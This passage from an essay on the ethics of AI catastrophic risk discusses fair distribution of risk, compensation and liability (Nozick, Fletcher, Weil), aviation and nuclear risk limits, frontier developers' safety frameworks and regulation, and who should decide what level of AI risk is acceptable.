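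Some people will also not want the benefit at all. Imagine a woman who is content with an ordinary lifespan and thinks that living for centuries would spoil much of what she values. Anyone in her position would have a reason not to risk death for something she does not want, so her objection is more than a quirk of taste, which Scanlon would not count as a ground for rejecting a principle. Like Jeb, she gets only the risk. His complaint failed because the risk was one in a million, and a 10% risk is 100,000 times greater.

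Steuwer offers a useful test for such cases, which is whether you would have had to accept the risk yourself to help someone. You must call an ambulance for an injured stranger even if this creates a tiny chance that the ambulance will hit you, so you can hardly complain when someone else imposes a risk that small on you for a similarly good reason. But nobody has to accept a 10% risk of death to save a stranger, let alone to help him live to 1,000, so the developer cannot tell the woman that she would have had to accept the risk anyway.

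This does not quite prove that she can reject the principle. She may favour herself over strangers, but the developer should be impartial between her and the dying man. If his complaint against a ban is stronger than hers against a launch, she may have to give way, unless it also matters how the developer would harm her. Kumar thinks that people can object to some conduct, such as treating them unfairly or threatening their autonomy, whatever its results. Imposing a one-in-ten chance of death on someone who has refused it, for a benefit she does not want, is a strong candidate for such conduct.

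A person can withhold consent for any reason or none, which is what made unanimous consent impossible, but she can reasonably reject a principle only if her reason is strong enough compared with other people's. Her reason would probably be too weak at a one-in-a-million risk, as Jeb's was, but very strong at 10%. A developer that does not know which figure is closer to the truth therefore does not know whether it can justify the risk to her.

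## Who gains, who is exposed and who can be compensated

The woman who is content with an ordinary lifespan can object both to the size of the risk and to the fact that other people would get the benefit. Sven Ove Hansson and the legal scholar George Fletcher have each tried to say when people share a risk on fair terms.

### Risks that people impose on each other

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, asked why courts make some people pay for accidents even though they took reasonable care. He answered that an injured person has a right to compensation if someone exposed her to a greater and different risk than she imposed in return. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so a driver hurt in a collision has no claim unless the other drove carelessly. Two aeroplanes in the same airspace also endanger each other equally, but a pilot endangers people on the ground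 who pose no danger to him, so he must pay for damage there even if he flew carefully.

In an English case, water from a new reservoir broke into a neighbouring coal mine, and the courts made the reservoir's owner pay even though building it was lawful. Fletcher thinks the mine's operator would have lost the case in a textile district full of dams and reservoirs, where each owner risked flooding the others. He contrasts this approach with one in which liability depends only on whether a risk does society more good than harm. Under that second approach, Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, gets no compensation if debris hits him, as long as aviation does more good than harm.

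Two frontier developers are like two aeroplanes in flight, since each endangers the other's staff about as much as its own. A farmer who has never used a chatbot is like someone on the ground, because nothing he does could cause a catastrophe for the developer. By Fletcher's standard, the developer would owe the farmer compensation for any harm, even if it had taken every precaution. Fletcher excuses people who could not have known about a danger, but a company can hardly claim this excuse if it has warned its investors about existential risks.

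Fletcher's standard determines who pays after an accident, not whether the risky activity may go ahead. It also sets no limit on how dangerous a mutual risk may be. If every country built its own superintelligence, the risks would be mutual, and everyone could be in more danger than before.

On Hansson's condition, exposing a person to a risk is permissible only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this condition even for someone who never drives, because lorries bring her food and an ambulance will come if she has a stroke. The advantage must reach each exposed person, so a gain for the average person is not enough.

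An AI developer could say that new medicines and cheaper goods will benefit the farmer too, but many of the benefits of superintelligence don't exist yet, as lorries and ambulances do, and nobody has committed to delivering them to him. The system must also be equitable. Suppose the developer's owners expect to gain $1 trillion, the farmer expects to save $20 a year on fertiliser, and they all face the same chance of death. If that chance were small enough, the farmer might gain on balance, but few people would call the terms fair.

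### Who is exposed and who gains

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud to weapons. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm within five years. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each of seven groups was to a given risk and how responsible the group was for dealing with it.

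AI users and the public affected by AI received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically received 3 or 4, mainly because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly received 2. For responsibility, general-purpose developers scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most. The affected public scored only 2 or 3 on most risks. One expert wrote that the public lacks "both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

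Saeri and colleagues point out that other industries show the same split. The public is most vulnerable to plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing them. Compulsory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible strong reasons to protect everyone else, whereas similar arrangements for AI are new or missing. The public's complaint is therefore that AI developers may lose much less than the public if they do their job badly, not simply that the public depends on experts, as every air passenger does.

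The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design, and it fell to 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. But the study's definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period.

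The difference in vulnerability matters most for harms that some people survive, such as fraud, unemployment and cyberattacks. Extinction would kill the developer's staff along with everyone else, but the difference in gains would remain. Suppose a developer's value rises from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. A founder who owns 2% of it gains $20 billion, and a saver who owns $1,000 of its shares gains $1,000. A farmer with no shares gains nothing from the rise, though he faces the same chance of extinction as the founder. The share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will not help people who have no savings to invest.

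People other than owners also benefit. A nurse in a village without a doctor might gain more from a cheap medical chatbot than a patient in a city full of specialists. Poorer workers are more exposed to some harms, but not all. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors and gave lower ratings to agriculture and hotels, which use less AI.

But people in poorer countries often have less protection when something goes wrong. A translator who loses her job in a rich country may receive unemployment benefits, and her government can tax the AI company if it is based there. A translator in another country who loses the same job has no claim on that tax revenue. *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* proposes letting the people affected by risky projects in poorer countries take part in the decision, and requiring special caution about losses to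 the most vulnerable. A person with few possessions can be ruined by a loss that a rich person would barely notice, so this caution conflicts with Nick Bostrom's suggestion that poor people should want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose.

A developer or government might promise to share the gains later. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread widely today partly because economies and states need people's work and consent. If AI replaced that work, strikes and even votes might lose some of their force. People waiting for their share would then have less power to enforce that promise.

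### Banning a risk or paying for it

If a developer cannot share the benefits fairly, it might still pay the people who bear the risk. In *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick describes three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Ban it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm follows.
2. Permit it if the person who acts compensates anyone he harms.
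3. Permit it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not he harms them.

Nozick calls compensation full if it leaves a person no worse off than she would have been without the act. He gives several reasons why a society should not permit every harm for which the victim is fully compensated, and one is the fear this would cause. If a man told you that he might break your arm next month and would compensate you fully if he did, you would probably spend the month jumping at noises behind you. A system that allowed this would also frighten many people who were never attacked, and they would receive no compensation.

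Full compensation also gives all the profit to whoever imposes the risk. Suppose a developer would pay up to $1,000 to expose you to a risk, and you would accept as little as $100. If you negotiated, you might settle on $500, but if the developer could expose you first and pay full compensation later, you would get only $100.

Nozick does not want to ban every risk that people haven't agreed to either, because finding and asking everyone in advance can cost more than a useful act is worth. He adds that whoever imposes a ban sometimes owes compensation to the person it restricts. A community that forbids a man with epilepsy to drive should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because nearly everyone else may drive. It owes nothing to a manufacturer who is forbidden to use an unusually dangerous process but can still earn a living in other ways. A frontier developer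 is more like the manufacturer, so on this principle a government that forbade it to build superintelligence would not owe it compensation for lost profits.

The philosopher Peter Railton objected that Nozick's scheme makes compensation "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* illustrates the objection with a bully who repeatedly violates another person's rights and pays in full each time. The victim may be no poorer, but the bully still shows no respect for those rights. Similarly, a new bicycle makes up for the loss of a stolen one but does not undo the theft.

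Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can repair the wrong as well as the loss if it expresses regret. A developer that set aside money for damages before releasing a model, and planned to do the same for the next one, would struggle to express regret convincingly. Hayenhjelm also warns that a person who is poor enough may be better off overall after being exploited and paid, but this does not make the exploitation right.

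### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Endörfer compares Nozick's second and third options using the case of Jeb. In his version, falling debris costs Jeb an arm, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. Ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of the same injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, or 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more. Either scheme would cost about $5 million.

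*Ex ante* contractualists judge a principle by people's prospects. Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so these contractualists have no reason to prefer the first. If the airlines offered everyone a dollar instead, *ex ante* contractualists would have to prefer the dollar. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has just lost an arm that he has already received his dollar.

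One reply is that people dislike large losses and would sensibly give up a dollar for the promise of $500,000 if they lost an arm. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would still persuade them to give up the promise. For ten million people, this would mean spending $100 billion to avoid paying $5 million, which seems absurd. But contractualists compare burdens one person at a time, so they cannot object to the total if many people each pay a small share.

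Another reply is that other people would have a duty to help Jeb after the accident. If they need only take him to hospital, he still cannot replace his lost earnings. But if they must give him help worth $500,000, *ex post* contractualists, who look at what finally happens to people, could permit air travel too. The *ex ante* version would then lose its main advantage of permitting ordinary activities that the *ex post* version seems to forbid.

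Endörfer concludes that victims of useful but risky activities have a claim to compensation for the harm they actually suffer. This seems right, and it means that an AI developer cannot compensate these victims by giving everyone free access to a chatbot. Free access is like the 50 cents, but a patient whose hospital closes after an AI-assisted cyberattack needs someone to pay for her treatment.

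Compensation does not make every risk permissible. Endörfer says nobody may fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, even if the shooter would pay for the injury. Risks of death are even harder to justify, because no payment can make up for death. If a practice is almost certain to kill someone, Endörfer would usually permit it only if banning it would lead to more deaths or harms of similar weight. Ambulances could meet this test because they save people who would otherwise die, but an airline that only shortened journeys could not.

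### Harm that nobody can repair

Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, considers limiting risky policies according to whether the damage could be repaired. One version of her principle makes it wrong to risk the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing, as in extinction. The other makes it wrong to risk damage that could be repaired in principle but not realistically, which might include a worldwide collapse of the power grid.

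This approach suits AI because a government can often tell whether it could repair a harm even when nobody knows how likely the harm is. The first version would not ban driving, since a road death is a permanent loss but does not end humanity. But if any chance of an irreparable loss is enough for a ban, the problem of paralysis returns. The principle would forbid a risky mission to deflect an asteroid, although doing nothing could also end in extinction. Avoiding that result would require comparing the chances, which the principle seemed to make unnecessary.

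After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. When one person dies, payment can go to her family. Nozick imagines that people could also sell the right to their own posthumous compensation while alive, and so enjoy some of the money. But nobody would buy that right if the event that killed the seller would also kill the buyer and leave no court to enforce the claim.

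The developer would therefore have to choose Nozick's third option and pay everyone in advance. At Endörfer's rate, compensating eight billion people for a 10% risk of losing an arm would cost $50,000 each, or $400 trillion in total. That is several times what the world produces in a year, and the risk here is death rather than the loss of an arm. A firm worth $1 trillion could pay each person $125 by giving away everything it had, which would cover a one-in-4,000 risk of losing an arm.

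### Making developers bear the risk

Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that must pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already applies strict liability to such activities, so the person responsible must pay for injuries even if he was careful. But according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American law generally requires victims of AI harm to prove negligence, and it tightly limits punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation.

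Strict liability works badly when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion (1% of $100 trillion). But the firm cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion).

If the release would earn the firm $50 billion, the firm would profit by going ahead, even though the expected harm is 20 times that. A $20 billion precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 billion of expected harm but save the firm at most $5 billion, so the firm would have no financial reason to take it. Doubling the possible damage to $200 trillion would not change the firm's calculation. Weil writes in the magazine Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care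 how much worse the harm might be.

Insurance can help with smaller harms. An insurer that charges more for a dangerous model gives the developer a reason to make it safer before anyone is hurt. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. In the example, however, an extra $100 billion of insurance would raise the expected payment only from $10 billion to $11 billion.

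Nozick asked whether a society may forbid a risky act to someone who could not pay for the harm it might cause. He found this hard to answer, because a ban also restricts people who would never have hurt anyone, but allowing the act leaves others to bear any harm that results. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance. If they required AI developers to insure fully against every AI catastrophe, no developer could get the cover, and the rule would amount to a ban.

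In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and to contribute after a serious accident at another operator's reactor. The law also caps the total they have to pay. The contributions give each operator a reason to care about safety at other plants, but the cap leaves the public to bear any damage above it, as victims or as taxpayers. A legislature may decide that nuclear power is worth this subsidy, but a similar cap for AI would further widen the gap between expected harm and expected payment.

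In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for a catastrophe before it happens. If an AI system caused a harm that revealed a danger of something much worse, a court would add punitive damages for that danger. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains that the damages developers expect to pay should roughly equal the harm they expect to cause.

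Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance of $100 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $10 billion. Without punitive damages, the trillion-dollar firm's expected payment is at most $100 million. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a smaller warning incident. If a court would award about $200 billion after that incident, including punitive damages, the firm's expected payment would rise to about $10 billion, giving it a good reason to pay for precautions.

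Punitive damages work less well if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, as in the earlier example. Even if the firm lost everything after a warning incident, a 5% chance of such an incident would add only $50 billion to its expected payment, while the expected harm is $1 trillion. Punitive damages therefore suit small risks of catastrophe better than the 10% risk that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes.

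They also depend on a warning incident happening before a catastrophe. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability has trouble with dangers that are unlikely to produce such incidents. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts that companies might learn to prevent the warning incidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore set higher damages for incidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would need good evidence of that connection, and some of it would have to come from the companies they were judging.

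Punitive damages would not necessarily make the distribution fairer either. The few victims of a warning incident might share $200 billion while billions of other exposed people received nothing. A legislature could send the money to a public fund instead, but a fund in one country would still leave out most of the people at risk.

### Offering money for a nuclear waste site

People might not want compensation even if a developer could afford to pay them in advance. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) studied this problem in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, using the case of Switzerland, where the government needed somewhere to store nuclear waste. Economists had generally assumed that payment would make people more willing to help, but the social researcher Richard Titmuss had argued that paying blood donors makes them less willing because it weakens their sense of civic duty.

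Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports two Swiss surveys in which residents were less willing to accept a nearby waste site when offered money. Support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The amount offered made no difference to support.

These results are evidence that a developer cannot always buy agreement by offering more money. Other studies, however, have found that rewards such as lottery tickets can increase blood donations, so payment does not always backfire. The Swiss residents were also answering survey questions, and some might have decided differently if offered real money.

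The comparison with AI is also uncertain because few people feel a duty to let a private company put them at risk, whereas a resident may think that nuclear waste has to go somewhere and that accepting it is a duty to her country. Payment for AI risk would therefore have less goodwill to destroy. It might even seem fairer than asking people to bear the risk for nothing. But an unexpected cheque from an AI company could alarm people who had never thought about the danger.

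The public may still be owed something even if few people support a paid offer. A resident may refuse to sell her agreement and still expect compensation if the waste leaks into her well. Neither the 24.6% who would have taken the offer nor the 50.8% who agreed without payment could accept the danger on behalf of the others, unless the community had some right to decide for everyone who lived there.

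## Who sets the acceptable level of AI risk

Public bodies regularly accept risks on behalf of other people. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical limits on the risk they will accept. Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own limits and seldom express them as a probability of harm.

### How much danger people put up with

In 1969 the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to work out how safe a technology has to be. He assumed that society accepts the risks it already lives with. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists his three main findings. People seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as those of a dangerous sport, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as those of a nearby power station. They seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with the cube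 of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Suppose an AI researcher willingly accepts a 10% risk of death from her own work. By Starr's thousandfold ratio, a farmer who had no choice about the risk would accept only 0.01% for the same benefit. Extinction would kill them both, so the researcher would have to keep the risk within the farmer's limit.

Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations with Starr's data and got different results. Starr's cube rule rested partly on the wages of miners, who earned more in more dangerous jobs. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work, not the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work, the rest of the wage rose roughly in proportion to the risk.

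The evidence on involuntary risks was thinner. Starr had only four points, and he placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it has no benefit. The other three suggested that accepted risk rises with about the sixth power of the benefit. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so no single ratio relates them. Changing other assumptions could also move the points a long way. For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how far the economy would shrink without it, whereas the industry's output came to about $100 a person.

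Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept more risk when they can control or avoid it. So Starr was probably right that people treat voluntary and involuntary risks differently, but his figure of 1,000 deserves little trust, and he attached caveats to it himself.

His method also treats ordinary behaviour as agreement, even when people did not know about a risk or could not avoid it, such as a poor family living beside a chemical works. *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) describes several obstacles to using formal methods like this one to settle public controversies about risk.

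### Limits for aircraft and reactors

The best-known limit in aviation is one in a billion per flight-hour, and it applies separately to each failure that could cause a fatal crash. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, engineers set this limit after attributing a tenth of past accidents to faults in aircraft systems, a rate of four accidents per 10 million flight-hours. They chose a target of fewer than one accident per 10 million flight-hours, assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the target by 100.

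At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years has about a 9% chance of suffering one particular failure of this kind. The calculation includes a decision about how much safer flying ought to become and a convenient round number of failures, although it looks technical. European guidance describes such figures as "aids to engineering judgment", according to the training company Sassofia (2024).

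In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopts safety standards under powers that Congress gave it. Its Federal Register documents refer to an advisory committee on new rules, and the public can comment on drafts. Manufacturers must then show that their aircraft comply. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* includes guidance on how to justify their assumptions and data.

Britain's limits on nuclear risk came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", but thought the public had too little information. The Health and Safety Executive (1988) published the guidelines and revised them in 1992. They treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of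 the public as intolerable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a nuclear operator has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

The regulator also used a number to decide when an old nuclear site no longer needs a licence. The law requires that there be "no danger", and the news site edie reported that the regulator took this to mean a yearly risk of death of at most one in a million. The regulator preferred a figure to a phrase such as "very low risk".

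Elected politicians limited their part in these judgements. In 1989 an MP asked the energy minister, Michael Spicer, to give evidence on tolerable nuclear risk at the inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C station. Spicer declined because the regulator had already given evidence, according to Hansard (1989), the record of parliamentary debates. Strict limits also have critics. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blames high costs and delays partly on a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success.

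A limit on each person's risk can also be too lax for a catastrophe that kills everybody at once. An AI system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction each year would just meet the British limit, but it would cause 800,000 expected deaths a year and have about a 1% chance of ending humanity within a century. In 2001 the regulator proposed a separate limit for large accidents, under which a yearly chance above one in 5,000 of an accident that kills 50 or more people would be intolerable. A limit for extinction would presumably have to be far lower.

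### What the companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define such thresholds too. Twelve companies later published safety frameworks describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks.

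These frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the company must filter the model's answers and protect the model against theft before release. Capability thresholds are attractive because a company can test what a model can do, but has no good way to measure the chance that somebody will use it to kill a million people.

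Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect stand-in for risk. Two models may be equally good at biology, but one that anyone can download is more dangerous than one that only vetted laboratories can use. A company that picks a capability threshold accepts whatever risk remains below it, so it has a risk tolerance even if it never states one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

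All twelve AI companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Most promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development, and did not make clear who could order one. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the whole industry.

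The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard that people at the assessors' own organisation, SaferAI, helped write. The scores also cover companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, which could be better or worse.

Newer frameworks have not closed the gap. OpenAI's 2025 version defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability at which the risk of such harm becomes too high. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, despite its leading score.

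In established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risk. This order matters because an engineer who chose a bridge's required strength after testing the finished bridge could approve almost anything. A developer that does not define acceptable risk until it has a model ready to sell is in a similar position. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that new AI safety practices often fit badly with established procedures and may even undermine them.

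### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria.

The code also requires each provider to state and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and to apply them. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider may not simply go ahead. But the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. The provider writes the standard and makes the first judgement. The AI Office can then question that judgement, demand information and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

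Outside review of this kind is an advance on a voluntary promise, but it differs from British nuclear regulation, where the regulator set the numbers and operators had to meet them. An official who thinks an AI provider's limit is too lax has no agreed figure to cite.

California's law SB 53 leaves even more to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company can lower its legal exposure by promising less in its framework, and a $1 million fine is small for a firm that may be worth $1 trillion.

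### Two per cent

Some individuals have named an acceptable level of risk, though the companies have not. In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*, naming it after the scholar of legend who trades his soul for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, a 2% risk would mean 160 million expected deaths.

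Some readers mistook Aaronson's limit on acceptable risk for a forecast. His later post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* distinguishes the two. His forecast was also around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, with at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead with "extreme caution". Someone who shared his limit could still want to stop if they agreed with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the danger is above 10%.

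Häggström uses "Faust parameter" more broadly, to mean the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. He gives no figure for his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well above 10%. He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time, because accepting a 2% risk for GPT-5 would seem to mean accepting it again for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company.

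If each release carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per release, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

| Risk per release | Survive 10 releases | Survive 35 releases | Survive 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry only about 0.06%.

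The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the 2% is the chance that a safety method used by every company does not work. Then either all 35 models are safe or the first release is fatal, and the total risk is still 2%. The actual total is probably between 2% and the formula's result, since companies share methods but each new model can also do things that earlier ones could not.

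Aviation engineers avoided much of this problem by setting a limit on total risk and dividing it among 100 possible failures. Nobody has done the same for AI. If seven companies each released five models, each with a 2% risk of killing everyone, no company would exceed a limit of 2% per model, but together they would have about an even chance of killing everyone. A company cannot enforce a shared limit by itself because it does not control its competitors' releases.

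### What calculation cannot settle

Better forecasts would help whoever divided up that total, but they would not determine how large it should be. The person who sets a limit has to decide which harms to count, how to treat uncertainty and which mistakes are worse, all of which are partly questions of value.

The harms that a risk framework covers can change between versions. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tested whether models were dangerously persuasive, but the 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion. By contrast, Raman and colleagues expanded their recommendations. Their draft covered mainly malicious use, and after workshops with outside experts they added harms such as discrimination and economic disruption.

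Whether a risk seems acceptable depends partly on how risk is defined. Ziosi and colleagues discuss one international standard that defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and another that defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A release that was likely to enrich a company but had a small chance of killing strangers could look acceptable under the first definition and unacceptable under the second.

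The acceptable level of risk also depends on whose deaths count. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths if only people alive today count, but 10 billion if one includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a figure Häggström takes from Nick Bostrom. Häggström is wary of relying on such calculations, but no measurement could show which one is right to use.

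Uncertainty raises similar problems. If experts' estimates run from almost nothing to more than 10%, a regulator could use the average, the highest credible figure, or whatever the developer can prove. Raman and colleagues, like Häggström, would err on the side of safety, but a regulator with the same evidence could instead wait for proof of danger.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid judging which mistakes are worse, because how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose releasing a dangerous AI model would do 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. The developer should then hold the model back if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about one in 1,000. If releasing a dangerous model would do only 100 times as much harm, the limit rises to about one in 100.

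People can also underestimate the harm of caution. Aaronson believes that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world but made it more dependent on fossil fuels, which worsened climate change.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A safety researcher ought to advise a government this way, but still makes value judgments when choosing which dangers to test for and when to stop testing.

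According to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Starr similarly held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that putting experts in charge of the decision is a sign of autocracy. They accuse AI companies of taking over a decision that belongs to the public. In their view, talk of an arms race and of speculative existential dangers has helped the companies weaken established safety standards.

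Häggström thinks the existential danger is real, so he disagrees with Khlaaf and Myers West about what the companies are getting wrong. But all three deny that the companies should decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they say that broad democratic deliberation set the older American limits. Engineers seem more likely to have come up with the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft, which public authorities later adopted. Those authorities did at least answer to elected governments, and they did not sell the aircraft they regulated.

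### Whose values

Academic experts have no product to sell, which may make them a better choice than companies to set the acceptable level of AI risk. But in *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that the scholars who study existential risk are unrepresentative. They describe the field's most influential approach as a mixture of three beliefs: that technology should carry people beyond their present biological limits, that the best world is the one with the greatest total happiness, and that the far future often matters more than the present.

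These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

They also cite evidence about who holds these views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the belief in total happiness. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Much of the field's money has come from billionaires.

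Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars do more than study these questions, because the field has deliberately sought influence and its ideas have reached the United Nations and the British government. In a later version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they again call for more varied approaches and more democratic judgement. They want researchers to separate the study of how extinction might happen from the question of how bad it would be.

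They admit that an unpopular belief can still be true. Their criticism has less force against the plain claim that AI might soon kill everyone. A farmer can object to that without a theory about the next billion years, and Häggström now thinks arguments about the far future are an unnecessary detour. The criticism is strongest against attempts to say what would make the risk worth taking. For example, Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in exchange for answers to questions such as what came before the Big Bang, but many people would accept only a much smaller risk for them.

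### Experts and public fear

If a few scholars should not set the limit, perhaps the public should, though people often judge small probabilities badly. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) note in *Risk Within Reason* that people find it very hard to distinguish a one-in-10-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk, though the second is 100 times greater.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that experts should have more power over regulation because strong feelings make people neglect probability. In an experiment he discusses, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. A government that followed such feelings could spend heavily on a frightening but tiny danger and ignore a dull one that kills thousands. Sunstein thinks officials should respect people's values but not act on their factual mistakes.

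The psychologist Paul Slovic accepts that people make such mistakes and helped to document them. In studies from the 1970s, students and members of a women's civic group overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes. But he and his colleagues also found that people who called nuclear power very risky expected few deaths from it in an average year and worried about how many it might kill in a disastrous one. They also cared whether a risk was voluntary, familiar and under their control, which a count of expected deaths leaves out.

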